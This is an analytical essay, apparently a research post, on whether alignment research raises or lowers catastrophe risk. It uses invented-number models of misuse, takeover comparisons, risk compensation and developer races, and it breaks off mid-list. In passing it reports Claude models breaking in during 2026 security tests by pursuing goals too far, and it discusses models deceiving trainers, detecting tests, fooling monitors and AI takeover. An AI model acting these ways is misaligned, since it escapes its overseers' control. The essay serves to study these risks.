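Even if we knew that the aligned world is safer, a given piece of alignment research might not make us safer. Research can make it more likely that alignment will succeed, but can't guarantee it, and can also change how dangerous each world is.

Let q, a and m now stand for the values under the baseline, and q', a' and m' for the values if people do the research. The change in total risk is

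*[q'a' + (1 − q')m'] − [qa + (1 − q)m].*

Adding and subtracting q'a and (1 − q')m, then collecting terms, gives

*change in risk = (q' − q)(a − m) + q'(a' − a) + (1 − q')(m' − m).*

The term (q' − q)(a − m) is the effect of making success more or less likely. It multiplies the change in the chance of success by the difference in risk between the two worlds. If research raises q and the aligned world is safer, this term is negative, so it lowers risk. Comparing the two worlds gives only the sign of this term.

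The term q'(a' − a) is the effect of changing how dangerous the aligned world is. Research can make that world more dangerous by giving operators finer control, including operators who want to do harm. This change only matters if alignment succeeds, so the formula multiplies it by the chance of success.

The term (1 − q')(m' − m) does the same for the world where alignment fails. Capability spillover could make an unaligned system more powerful, and false assurance could lead people to trust it. Research could also lower m, for example by making it easier to notice that something has gone wrong.

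In the next example, with invented numbers, the research clearly makes success more likely, and success is clearly good.

| | Baseline | With the research |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving alignment | 50% | 60% |
| Risk if alignment succeeds | 10% | 14% |
| Risk if alignment fails | 40% | 43% |
| Total risk | 25% | 25.6% |

The greater chance of success contributes 0.1 × (10 − 40) = −3 points. The more dangerous aligned world contributes 0.6 × (14 − 10) = +2.4 points, and the more dangerous unaligned world contributes 0.4 × (43 − 40) = +1.2. The sum is +0.6 points, so the research does slight net harm. Although the project was a mistake, everyone involved should still hope that alignment succeeds, because in the column with the research, the aligned world has less than a third of the risk of the unaligned one.

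Small changes in the estimates could reverse this conclusion. If the research raised the risk in the aligned world only to 13%, the total risk would stay the same, and at 12% the total would fall by 0.6 points. Making the methods harder for others to repurpose might therefore be enough to make the research lower the total risk.

Research can also lower total risk even when solving alignment would raise it. Suppose that in Case 2 a project raises the chance of solving alignment from 10% to 20%. Since the aligned world is twice as dangerous, this adds 2 points of risk. But if the project also makes unaligned systems easier to detect and shut down, so that m falls from 20% to 15%, that removes 0.8 × 5 = 4 points, and total risk falls from 22% to 20%.

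How the total divides among the three terms is partly a convention. One could instead multiply the changes in a and m by the old probabilities, q and 1 − q, and use a' − m' in the term for success. In the example of net harm, the terms would then be −2.9, +2 and +1.5, which also add up to +0.6. The formula also takes a and m as given, but they are hard to estimate from cases of success and failure, because a world where alignment succeeds may be safer for other reasons.

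### Which techniques make misuse easier

Much of what Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say about particular techniques bears on how research changes a and m. One technique they discuss is representation engineering, in which researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to a trait such as honesty, and insert them to make the model more honest. The same method can make a model dishonest. They also discuss training on feedback, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. This lets whoever chooses the feedback choose how the model behaves.

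How much a technique adds to misuse depends on who can apply it. Anyone who can use a model can try a jailbreak. Training on feedback requires at least permission to fine-tune the model, and representation engineering requires access to its internals. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, lets anyone use all three techniques.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider misuse by users and by designers. Training a model to be helpful and honest benefits users whatever they want help with. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals, and a small amount of further fine-tuning can undo the refusal training. Designers can train the system towards harmful goals directly, whether by choice or because a government forces them to.

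A feature that researchers want for safety can also help the wrong people. For example, if a system is corrigible, people can correct it from outside, so they can also redirect it to a new purpose.

The argument plausibly explains how the techniques could be misused, but it doesn't estimate how often this would lead to a catastrophe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two studies on biological weapons that found no significant difference between the attack plans of people with internet access and those of people who also had a language model. More recent company evaluations found signs that models had become more useful for such work. These findings concern what models can do, so they are only indirect evidence of what alignment techniques add. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter "necessarily speculative", but still think it likely that some influential techniques increase the chance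 of a misuse catastrophe.

Misuse on a smaller scale is better documented. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that alignment methods are already tools for censorship and manipulation. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Developers use the same technique to stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb. Ball and Hackemann also describe how Elon Musk's chatbot Grok shifted towards his political views, apparently because of changes to its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer places before a conversation.

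These cases show that people with power over a model do use alignment methods for their own ends. They don't show a catastrophe in sense (a), and some of the harm would have happened without alignment research because, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge, a government can censor AI by banning models. They don't want alignment research to stop, because criminals could use unprotected models more easily and alignment failures will matter more as systems become more autonomous.

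### Alignment without more misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that some approaches could reduce misalignment without increasing misuse. One is to align systems with a group so broad that it includes everyone. But they recognise that somebody with access can later use the same techniques to align the system with a narrower group.

Another possibility is static alignment, where a system's goals match people's goals at one time but don't change with them. A dynamically aligned system adapts to whatever its operators come to want, which makes it useful for a long and changing plan, including a plan to seize power. A statically aligned system is harder to misuse in this way, but it can become misaligned as people's goals change. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which kind of alignment current techniques produce.

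They also suggest research on systems that follow habits instead of planning, and on how to give systems goals with suitable limits. A very capable agent might resist misuse if it had a stable goal of doing so. But customers may not want to buy an assistant that refuses them, and stable goals are dangerous if they are the wrong ones.

They think one existing line of research, robustness, is a good candidate for easing the tradeoff. Robustness means that a system keeps behaving reliably in unfamiliar situations and under deliberate attack. Improving it would make jailbreaks harder without giving anyone a new way to set the system's goals. But robustness protects whatever goals the system already has, including a dictator's, so it protects better against users than against principals.

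Another of their candidates is AI control, which tries to keep a system from doing harm even if the system works against its developers. In the formula, control can lower m without changing q, which makes it attractive to someone who doesn't know whether the aligned world is safer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also propose a wider programme, "worst-case AI safety", to look for ways to prevent a takeover without giving people fine-grained control over a system's behaviour. It is unclear how far this can go, since commercial developers want fine-grained control for ordinary reasons.

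### Limiting who can misuse aligned systems

Policy can change a and m too. In 2023, Guest and colleagues proposed that governments license the development of powerful AI, refuse licences to actors likely to be malicious, and control access to the large computing clusters needed for this development. At the time, the most powerful systems cost tens of millions of dollars to train, so few actors could build one. Guest and colleagues expected it to be more important to stop people from getting full access to systems that others had built. Somebody with the weights of a large language model could largely remove its safety features for a few hundred dollars on consumer computers. They suggested improving information security and possibly limiting publication of the most powerful models' weights. The public could still use these models through a website or similar service, where the developer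 keeps some control.

They also wanted funders to ask how much each alignment project would reduce accidents and misuse, how much it would increase them, and whether anything could prevent the increase. These questions come close to comparing actions in words rather than numbers, but they leave out the chance that the work would have happened anyway.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung put more weight on governance than on narrow technical work. They use the term "uniform improvements" for social changes that reduce the risk of takeover without increasing the risk of misuse, or vice versa. Their examples include less competitive racing between companies or states, mandatory external risk assessments before deployment, and clear liability for harm. If such a measure lowers both a and m and doesn't change q, it lowers total risk whichever world is more dangerous. A large increase in government funding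 for alignment research would not be a uniform improvement, because it would still involve the tradeoff between misalignment and misuse.

They expect governance to have more influence on misuse than on a sudden takeover. Misuse depends on who has access, what other resources they have and who is watching them. Laws would make little difference once a sufficiently powerful system that wants to disempower humanity has escaped control. If humans instead lose control gradually, because competition leads them to hand over one decision after another, social measures could matter a great deal for misalignment as well.

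Restricting access to powerful AI can concentrate power, a problem these proposals don't fully resolve. Guest and colleagues name totalitarian governments as possible bad principals, but their main remedies give governments more power over AI. Ball and Hackemann say the debate hasn't yet answered what to do when the state is the malicious actor. They call for tests that outsiders can run without the developer's cooperation, and for many competing models, so that no company or country decides what everyone hears. It is hard to have that competition while keeping powerful systems in few hands. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see the same difficulty with published weights, which let more people misuse a model but also help independent safety researchers and prevent a monopoly.

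In the earlier invented example, the aligned world had a 3% risk of catastrophe from outsiders and a 9% risk from principals. If strict limits on access cut the risk from outsiders to 1% but raised the risk from principals to 12%, the total risk, a, would rise from 12% to 13%.

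## When the condition is also evidence about the world

If researchers solved alignment, that would be evidence that the problem might have been easy or that developers might have been careful. Either could make the world safer whether or not alignment was solved, so part of the difference in risk between worlds with and without a solution may not be an effect of the solution, and research can't bring about that part.

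### Learning a fact and bringing it about

*The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of a standard textbook on causal inference (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016), distinguishes conditioning on a variable from intervening on it. When we condition, we look only at cases where the variable already has a certain value, which changes our beliefs but not the world. When we intervene, we set the value ourselves.

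Ice cream sales and violent crime rise together because both are more common in hot weather. If we hear that sales are low today, we can expect less crime, since it is probably cold, but if we close all the ice cream shops, crime will stay the same. Pearl and colleagues write P(Y | do(X = x)) for the probability of Y when we make X equal to x, to distinguish it from the ordinary conditional probability P(Y | X = x).

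The difficulty of alignment can play the same role as the weather. It affects whether researchers succeed, and it may also affect how dangerous the world is in other ways. For example, if alignment is hard because nobody can tell what goes on inside AI systems, many other failures will also be hard to foresee.

### When the total points the wrong way

As an invented example, suppose there are 2,000 equally likely futures. Alignment is easy in 1,000 of them, where researchers solve it 90% of the time, and hard in the other 1,000, where they solve it 20% of the time. The table shows how many futures end in catastrophe.

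| | Alignment solved | Risk | Alignment not solved | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy worlds | 63 of 900 | 7% | 5 of 100 | 5% |
| Hard worlds | 64 of 200 | 32% | 240 of 800 | 30% |
| All worlds | 127 of 1,100 | about 12% | 245 of 900 | about 27% |

Solving alignment adds two percentage points of risk in both easy and hard worlds, perhaps because it helps people misuse AI. Yet in the bottom row, worlds with a solution have less than half the risk of those without one, because 82% of the solved worlds are easy, compared with 11% of the unsolved ones.

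This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which an association between two variables appears, disappears or reverses when we divide a population into groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A larger share of people with known cases died in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China.

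To find the effect of solving alignment, we have to compare the risks within each kind of world and then average them using the overall chance of each kind, here 50%:

*risk if someone makes alignment succeed = 0.5 × 7% + 0.5 × 32% = 19.5%*

*risk if someone makes it fail = 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%.*

The difference is the two points we started with. Pearl and colleagues call the general rule the adjustment formula:

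*P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z),*

where the sum runs over every value z of the variable that defines the groups. They apply it to a drug that seems to do harm in the pooled data, because men recover more often than women and fewer of them took it. After adjustment for sex, 83% of patients would recover with the drug and 78% without it.

The mistake can change the verdict on a project. Suppose that research raises the chance of solving alignment by ten percentage points in both kinds of world and has no other effect. Someone who multiplied this by the gap in the bottom row would expect total risk to fall by about 1.6 points. In fact it rises from 18.6% to 18.8%. (The three-term formula for the change in risk still gives the right total, but only if one notices that the pooled risks with and without a solution also change, because the mix of easy and hard worlds in each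 column does.)

The bias could also go the other way. If people work hardest on alignment when AI looks most dangerous, the worlds where alignment is solved will tend to be the more dangerous ones. Comparing them with other worlds will then make solving alignment look worse than it is, just as a strong drug can look harmful because the patients who take it are often the sickest.

### When not to divide the worlds

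Dividing the worlds into groups is wrong if the solution affects which group a world ends up in. Suppose the same 2,000 futures are divided into "well defended" and "poorly defended" instead of "easy" and "hard", and worlds with a solution are more often well defended because people use trustworthy AI systems to build the defences. Solving alignment then raises the chance of good defences from 11% to 82%, and this increase is part of its effect. The right comparison is therefore the bottom row, where a solution cuts the risk from about 27% to about 12%.

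These cases can produce exactly the same data, so no statistic can tell them apart, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasises. We need to know what causes what. For instance, if developers were careful from the start and therefore succeeded at alignment, we should compare worlds where they were equally careful, but if alignment research made them careful, we should count their caution as one of its benefits.

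Nobody has a record of 2,000 futures, so the numbers for alignment have to come from judgement. A forecaster can still avoid the mistake by imagining one world, with the difficulty of the problem and the set of developers fixed, and asking how much the risk there would change if alignment succeeded.

### Which worlds a project changes

The adjusted figures above describe what would happen if someone made alignment succeed, or fail, in every world. A real project changes the outcome only in worlds where the outcome was in doubt. If the project affects only the chance of success, then for each kind of world we can multiply how likely that kind of world is, how much the project raises the chance of success there, and how much success changes the risk there. Adding up the results gives the change in total risk.

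Suppose, in another invented example, that easy and hard worlds are equally likely, and that solving alignment adds 2 points of risk in easy worlds and removes 10 in hard ones. On average, solving alignment removes 4 points of risk. But a project that raises the chance of solving it by five percentage points in easy worlds and does nothing in hard ones adds an average of 0.5 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.05 points of risk.

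*Which World Gets Saved* (Trammell, 2018) makes a similar point about preventing human extinction. Even if the future is good on average, the futures that a particular effort saves may not be. Suppose that humans are equally likely to be capable of lasting peace, which makes the future worth +100, or bound to keep fighting terrible wars, which makes it worth −50 (the numbers are invented). The average future is then worth +25, and so is the average future saved from an asteroid, because an asteroid is equally likely to hit either world. But if a nuclear war would end 1% of the peaceful worlds and 9% of the violent ones, then nine in ten of the worlds saved by preventing it are violent, and the average value of a saved world is 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35.

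Readers objected that many catastrophes would be accidents, which are weak evidence about whether people are violent, and Trammell conceded this. Another reader doubted that we could learn much about how humans will behave in the long run from one person's decision to start a war, since behaviour depends on circumstances and differs between people. These objections weaken the example about war more than the general point.

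Trammell also asks whether people should treat their own decision to reduce a risk as evidence about the future. They should under evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what one would expect on learning that one had done it. The adjustment formula follows causal decision theory, which judges an act by its effects, so it doesn't count the decision as evidence.

### Davidson on human and AI takeovers

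A takeover is also evidence about whoever carried it out. This point is central to *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025), a rough research note from Forethought. Here, a human takeover is a misuse catastrophe in which one person or a small group uses AI to seize control of the world, while an AI takeover is a misalignment catastrophe.

Davidson first compares the values of an average AI system with those of an average person. He expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would, because people fall well short of those standards and he finds current models nicer, more patient, more honest and more selfless. He attributes the difference to how people and models are shaped. Evolution rewarded selfishness whenever people could get away with it, and people still often gain from it during their lives. Developers try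 to reward only good behaviour, and they can watch a model much more closely than society can watch a person.

Davidson has doubts about how far this will continue. Developers may accidentally reward very capable systems for fooling them. More training may also happen in automated environments, such as programming tasks, where a system learns to make steady progress, use resources well and avoid anything the task doesn't need. A system with mainly these drives might do little of value with the future. He still expects some training in kindness to have an effect, so he thinks such a system would waste a lot but also create a lot that humans value.

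He then supposes that a takeover has happened. A system that seized power is probably worse than average, and AI values are more uncertain than human values, so the worst AI systems may be further below their average than the worst people are below theirs. This can reverse the ranking. In an invented example, 80% of AI systems would make the future worth 90 out of 100 and 20% would make it worth nothing, while half of all people would make it worth 80 and half 40. The following table gives the average value of the future after a takeover, depending on how much more likely the worse half of people, or the worst fifth of AI systems, are to seize power than the rest.

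| How much likelier those with worse values are to seize power | AI takeover | Human takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 72 | 60 |
| Twice as likely | 60 | 53 |
| Ten times as likely | 26 | 44 |
| Only they would do it | 0 | 40 |

The AI takeover becomes the worse one when the ratio passes about 3.3.

Davidson thinks an AI takeover may be fairly weak evidence about the AI's values. Whether a system seizes power depends mostly on whether it respects human control, the law and other people's freedom, and only partly on what it ultimately wants. A takeover would therefore show that training the system to accept correction had failed, but would be weaker evidence that training it to have good goals had also failed. He also doubts that AI systems will want things that make no sense to humans, because he thinks AI systems and humans form similar concepts of the world. Overall, though, he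 thinks we should worry more about AI if we suppose a takeover has happened.

It is also a reason to worry more about the human. People vary enormously in how moral they are, and Davidson expects whoever takes over to be self-obsessed, with "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness). Humans are also more likely than AI systems to be cruel for its own sake or out of revenge. But some people behave badly to get ahead, and they would have less reason to once they ruled a world of plenty. Davidson thinks it matters a great deal that an AI system able to take over would be competent enough to avoid huge mistakes, for example in handling threats, though he admits that a human ruler who followed AI advice could do equally well.

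Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. The "might" in his title is appropriate because his conclusion depends on how strongly each kind of takeover selects for bad values, and he has no measurement of either.

### Replies to Davidson

The most important objection in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* comes from the commenter evhub, who thinks Davidson is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. When someone asked whether the difficulty of alignment affects how bad an AI takeover would be, as well as how likely it is, the answer was that it affects both. If alignment is hard, AI systems are more likely to have values that lead them to take over, and those values are likely to be worse.

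This is the problem of easy and hard worlds again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI takeover has a 5% chance of happening in easy worlds, where it would destroy 20% of the future's value, and a 45% chance in hard worlds, where it would destroy 90%. If both kinds of world are equally likely, the average chance of a takeover is 25% and the average damage is 55%. Multiplying these averages gives an expected loss of about 14%, which is too low because nine in ten takeovers happen in hard worlds. The expected damage given a takeover is therefore 83%, and the expected loss is 0.25 × 83% ≈ 21%.

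Evhub guessed that alignment would be easy enough for Davidson to be right if developers kept to pre-training plus a little training on human feedback, but expected them to move to methods that reward results, as OpenAI had with its o1 model. Another commenter agreed that this would make alignment harder but thought developers could still shape a model's values by choosing its training data. The break-ins by Claude models during security tests in 2026 fit Davidson's own worry about task-driven systems fairly well, since the models pursued an assigned goal too far, but they don't show what such a system would do with the world once it controlled it.

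Several commenters doubted that a model's good behaviour reveals its values. A sufficiently capable system would behave well in training whatever its goals, because good behaviour earns the reward and keeps people from changing the system. Someone replied that if a system plays a kind character in every relevant situation, there is no practical difference between playing that character and being it. But a chance to take over the world would be unlike anything in training, so good behaviour before then is limited evidence of how the system would act when it had that chance. This worry applies mainly to the most capable systems, since a weak model could not plan its behaviour so carefully.

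Other commenters thought an AI takeover was far more likely than a human one to cause extinction. They argued that systems trained on rewards often learn goals their developers didn't intend, and that many such goals leave no room for humans. Hardly any competent person wants everyone dead, since most of what people want beyond physical comfort, whether love or fearful obedience, requires other people. The response was that no human has ever had this much power. Past conquerors needed followers, but a ruler who could replace people with more agreeable AI companions might not keep many people alive. Even so, one commenter thought extinction was much worse than tyranny, because a world with people in it can still improve.

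One participant read all of Davidson's arguments and concluded from them, with a lot of uncertainty, that a human takeover would be better in expectation. This is hard to call a misreading, because the evidence on each side is mostly guesswork about minds that don't exist yet.

### Trading one takeover for the other

Research that makes an AI takeover less likely can make a human takeover more likely, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's tradeoff between misalignment and misuse implies. A commenter on *The Alignment Trap* adds that almost any technique for giving an AI system good values would work even better for making it follow instructions, and whoever runs a major project will probably prefer a system that follows their own instructions.

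Davidson's ranking doesn't settle whether such research does net harm, because that also depends on how much the research changes the chance of each kind of takeover.

In the example where an AI takeover loses 83% of the future's value on average, suppose that research makes an AI takeover two percentage points less likely and a human takeover one point more likely. If the AI takeovers it prevents are typical, the research saves 2 × 0.83 = 1.66 points of value. It would do good on balance even if a human takeover lost everything, because the added risk would then lose only one point. But if the research works only in easy worlds, where an AI takeover loses 20%, it saves only 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 points. It would then be net-negative if a human takeover lost 70%, because the added risk would lose 0.7 points.

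The takeovers that research prevents may well be milder than average. A commenter on Davidson's note pointed out that the relevant comparison is between worlds where people just barely solve alignment and worlds where they just barely fail. In a near failure, the AI system is more likely to keep some human values, though such a near miss might instead be worse than a complete failure. Alignment work could also make the AI takeovers it doesn't prevent less bad. For instance, Davidson suggests training software agents in a simulated company with colleagues and customers, and sometimes rewarding them for how they treated people.

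Sometimes one kind of takeover would prevent the other. Davidson's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) introduces a report on how a small group could use AI to seize a country. Davidson says that preventing coups would deserve more work even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people work on it. A commenter objected that a coup might end the race to build powerful AI. If a human takeover loses 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover loses all of it, a human takeover that rules out an AI takeover is an improvement whenever the chance of an AI takeover would otherwise have been above 10%.

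The comparison depends on how high the chance of an AI takeover would have been in the worlds where coups succeed. Another participant in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that it would be low. Someone staging a coup has to trust AI systems with a lot of power, because most people oppose the plan and can't be relied on to supervise the systems. If the systems then hand power to the coup's leader, alignment was probably going well. If the chance of an AI takeover in such worlds were 4% (an invented figure), the coup would raise the expected loss from 4% to 10%, even if the chance across all worlds were 25%.

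The reply was that misaligned systems might hand over power only while they found the leader useful. A successful coup would also show that the world had neglected basic precautions, some of which protect against AI takeovers too. These arguments point in opposite directions and neither is quantified, but both are reasons not to use the overall chance of an AI takeover in this calculation.

Much of the work against coups avoids the tradeoff. Testing models for hidden loyalties, protecting them from tampering and disclosing what they can do should make both kinds of takeover harder. Preventing coup attempts may also reduce the risk from AI, since a plotter might train systems to deceive auditors or deploy them without safeguards. But a participant in the same discussion guessed that merging the leading companies' efforts into one central project would reduce the risk of misaligned AI and make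 a human takeover more likely, so anyone deciding whether to support a merger has to judge how bad each kind of takeover would be.

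## Effects on deployment and on the pace of development

Safety research can make each AI system less dangerous and still raise total risk, if it leads developers to release systems they would otherwise have held back. In an invented example, a company has a 40% chance of releasing a powerful system, and the system has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if released. Total risk is 0.4 × 30% = 12%. Research then cuts the chance of catastrophe if released to 20%. This reassures the company and its customers, so the chance of release rises to 70%, and total risk rises to 0.7 × 20% = 14%.

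The research would break even if the chance of release rose only to 60%. More generally, let d be the chance of deployment and r the risk given deployment, with d' and r' for the values if people do the research. Total risk falls if

*d'/d < r/r'.*

Here r/r' is 1.5, so the research adds risk only if it makes deployment more than one and a half times as likely. Because no probability can exceed 100%, the research can do harm in this way only if the baseline chance of release is below two thirds. If the company had been 80% likely to release the system anyway, total risk would have been 24% without the research and 20% with it, even if the research had made release certain.

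A full comparison must also include the benefits of deployment. In the first example, the chance that the company releases the system and nothing goes wrong doubles from 28% to 56%, while the chance of a catastrophe rises by two points. The research is therefore net-negative only if a catastrophe is more than 14 times as bad as a successful release is good. That seems likely if the catastrophe is human extinction, but much less likely if it is an expensive accident.

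### Why developers might release a system too early

Safety research can weaken the two main reasons companies have to hold back a powerful system. The first is that the system may fail too badly to sell, as a cleaning robot that occasionally killed babies would. The second is that the people in charge don't want to die, so they won't release something they expect to kill them.

The first reason is commercial. Research may fix the failures that customers notice in today's systems, and their developer may then earn enough to build a stronger successor, which it expects to be just as safe. But the successor may have a new ability, such as telling when people are testing it, that the old fixes don't cover. If nobody had fixed the weaker systems, poor sales might have delayed the stronger one.

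The fear of death gives weaker protection than it seems, because developers don't bear the whole loss from a catastrophe. Even a developer who estimates the risk correctly will probably accept more of it than is good for everyone else, including future generations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer releases any system with a risk of catastrophe below 10%, but anything above 1% is too high for society. The developer won't release a system with a 12% risk, so it harms nobody. If research lowers the risk to 8%, the developer releases the system, and total risk rises from zero to 8%. Further research that lowered the risk to 0.5% would make the release worthwhile. In this example, a moderate amount of research is worse than either none or a lot.

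Developers may also misjudge the risk. If someone is about to release AGI, there have probably been few major AI disasters so far, and the people in charge may take this as a sign of safety. It isn't clear that they would underestimate the danger, though, since people are often very averse to risk.

How much safety the research adds depends partly on whether failure comes in degrees. If it does, any improvement reduces the eventual harm. If a system is either safe or catastrophic, research helps only by raising the chance that developers get everything right. One more project will hardly change that chance if the problem is so hard or so easy that the outcome is almost certain, so research does the most good when the outcome is in doubt. The invented figures below assume that research raises the chance of release by ten percentage points in either case.

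| | Chance that the system is safe | Chance of release | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard problem, baseline | 1% | 50% | 49.5% |
| Very hard problem, with research | 2% | 60% | 58.8% |
| Outcome in doubt, baseline | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| Outcome in doubt, with research | 60% | 60% | 24% |

The worst case combines a very hard problem, all-or-nothing failure and developers who underestimate the problem and so mistake a small advance for a solution. Someone who believes all three should worry about the research most likely to reassure developers, which is usually work on current products. But companies would probably do much of this work anyway, so an outside researcher who does it adds less harm and less benefit. Companies have less reason to fund abstract theory that would help every developer equally, so an outside researcher makes more difference there. That difference is good if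 the theory helps to make AGI safe, and bad if it only makes a system just short of AGI good enough to sell.

### When safer technology leads to more risk-taking

Economists call this kind of response risk compensation. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation* applies the idea to a single AI developer and shows that the response can more than cancel the improvement in safety, even if the developer is rational and knows the risks.

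In the model, S is the amount of safety work that outsiders have done, and C is how capable or widely deployed the system is, measured by its value to the developer if nothing goes wrong. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. A catastrophe is worth zero, and life without AI is worth k. The developer chooses C to maximise

*e^(−C/S) × (C + k).*

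The developer's best choice is C = S − k, or not to deploy if S is less than k. The table below shows the developer's choices for k = 1 and some invented amounts of safety work. The last column gives the expected value to an outsider who values life without AI at 10 instead of 1 and otherwise has the same preferences.

| Safety work | Capability chosen | Chance of survival | Value to the developer | Value to the outsider |
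|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 19 | 39% | 7.7 | 11.2 |

More safety work lowers the chance of survival in every row, because the developer responds by choosing a more capable system. That choice makes sense by the developer's own standards, under which expected value keeps rising. The outsider loses at first because the developer puts too little value on the world as it is. Whether the research is net-negative therefore depends on whose values count and how much good the more capable system does, as well as on the chance of survival.

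The result holds only if k is positive, which means the developer prefers life without AI to a catastrophe. If k were zero, the chance of survival would be about 37% no matter how much safety work people did. If k were negative, more safety work would raise that chance.

It also requires that the developer be able to increase capability further. Suppose that, for technical or commercial reasons, capability can't exceed 3. The first three rows stay the same, but the chance of survival rises to 74% with 10 units of safety work and 86% with 20. *Notes on risk compensation* gives aeroplanes as a real example of this U shape. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes. Early improvements led to more flying and therefore more crashes. Later ones made flying much safer, because passengers have little to gain from a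 more reckless flight.

Evidence on risk compensation from other fields is mixed. Studies of NASCAR, where driving slightly faster can win a race, found strong compensation. Many other studies, including some that followed up Peltzman's work, found little or none. Compensation may take years to appear, which makes it hard to measure. The delay is also a benefit, because risk is lower until people adjust.

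A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* doubted that AI developers were holding back. If they are already going as fast as they can, they have no caution to give up, and safety work is simply good. The reply was that developers were showing little restraint at the time, but there was a good chance they would show more in future. The commenter also thought that much technical safety work helps people agree on how large the risks are. This matters because, when estimates differ, the developer with the lowest estimate is most likely to go ahead.

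This suggests favouring work that makes a system safer if it will be released anyway, but does not also make safer a more powerful system that the developer is afraid to release. It also suggests favouring capability limits, as well as evaluations that correct a developer's underestimate of the risk, because neither adds safety that the developer could then offset by taking more risk.

### Races between developers

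Competition gives developers another reason to turn safety into performance. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is a tool for exploring this, built with the group Modeling Cooperation. The group's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a hypothetical breakthrough that lets every company align many of its systems cheaply. If the companies kept performance the same, their systems would be safer. But each company can also build more capable, riskier systems to beat its rivals, and this can cancel the entire safety benefit.

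In this model, careless companies are the easiest to make safer. They already operate near the highest performance they can reach, so they can't turn much extra safety into performance. Somewhat careful companies have held back some performance, and a small safety improvement may tempt them to use it. A large enough improvement brings them to the limit too, and further safety improvements then reduce risk.

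A safety improvement that loses all its benefit still does no net harm unless total risk rises above its original level. Modeling Cooperation notes that this can happen only if the improvement applies at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule decides who wins, a combination it considers very unlikely in practice.

In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find net harm under a wider range of conditions. In their model, two states race to use a technology that gives the winner a strategic advantage. Each can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A state gets 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, and both get −1 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between them and lies between 0 and 1. Both states may learn more over time, and a state that masters the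 technology can use it without risk.

In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and an attempt with the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. When the risk of the most powerful version is above about 20%, neither state uses it. The leader and the laggard both wait, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy only the weaker version. If research brings the risk just below 20%, states that are level switch to the most powerful version, so the risk of each attempt jumps from 5% to almost 20%. Below about 17%, they use the most powerful version they have whether they are ahead, behind or level. Each switch makes a disaster more likely over the whole race. Once both states have switched, further improvements reduce the risk.

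Safety research can therefore do net harm only if states are holding back and the improvement is just large enough to change their minds. Bitter enemies are already more willing to use a dangerous version, so safety research starts to help them sooner. Even so, enmity never lowers the risk of disaster in this model, and often raises it.

Stafford and colleagues assume that states choose between a few distinct versions, so their behaviour changes suddenly. They also assume that the states settle on the safest pattern of behaviour that is stable for both, so some of the restraint that the research destroys in their model might not have existed between real rivals. Their thresholds are therefore better evidence of how net harm could happen than of how likely it is.

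In the older model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, cheaper safety never backfires. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

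*s = μ/(en), or s = 1 if μ is at least en,*

where e is again enmity. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, safety is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams the risk is 80%, and with two teams and half the enmity it is zero.

Armstrong and colleagues model how teams skimp on precautions, but they don't include safety research. Suppose safety research halves how much precautions set a team back in the race, so that a team with capability c and precautions s scores c − s/2. This is equivalent to doubling μ, and with two teams and full enmity it cuts the risk from 50% to zero. Safety research can't do net harm in this model because chance fixes each team's capability, so no team can respond to the smaller setback by building something more dangerous.

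Information can do harm, though. In the case with a 50% risk, the figure rises to about 67% if each team knows its own capability or every team's. A team that learns it has a close rival has a reason to take fewer safety precautions. This complicates the case for evaluations, which may show developers both how dangerous a system is and how close their rivals are. The model's results are a reason to publish findings about danger more readily than findings about who is ahead, although a single test often reveals both.

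### Do safety findings slow only cautious developers?

A 2026 argument reaches a pessimistic conclusion from the opposite direction. It holds that safety research slows developers down, but only the cautious ones, so that reckless developers take the lead. The argument has four premises:

1. Developers with more capable AI improve it faster, because they attract more investment and can use their own systems for research.
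2. Cautious developers move more slowly than reckless ones, because they spend computing power on tests and stop to fix what they find.
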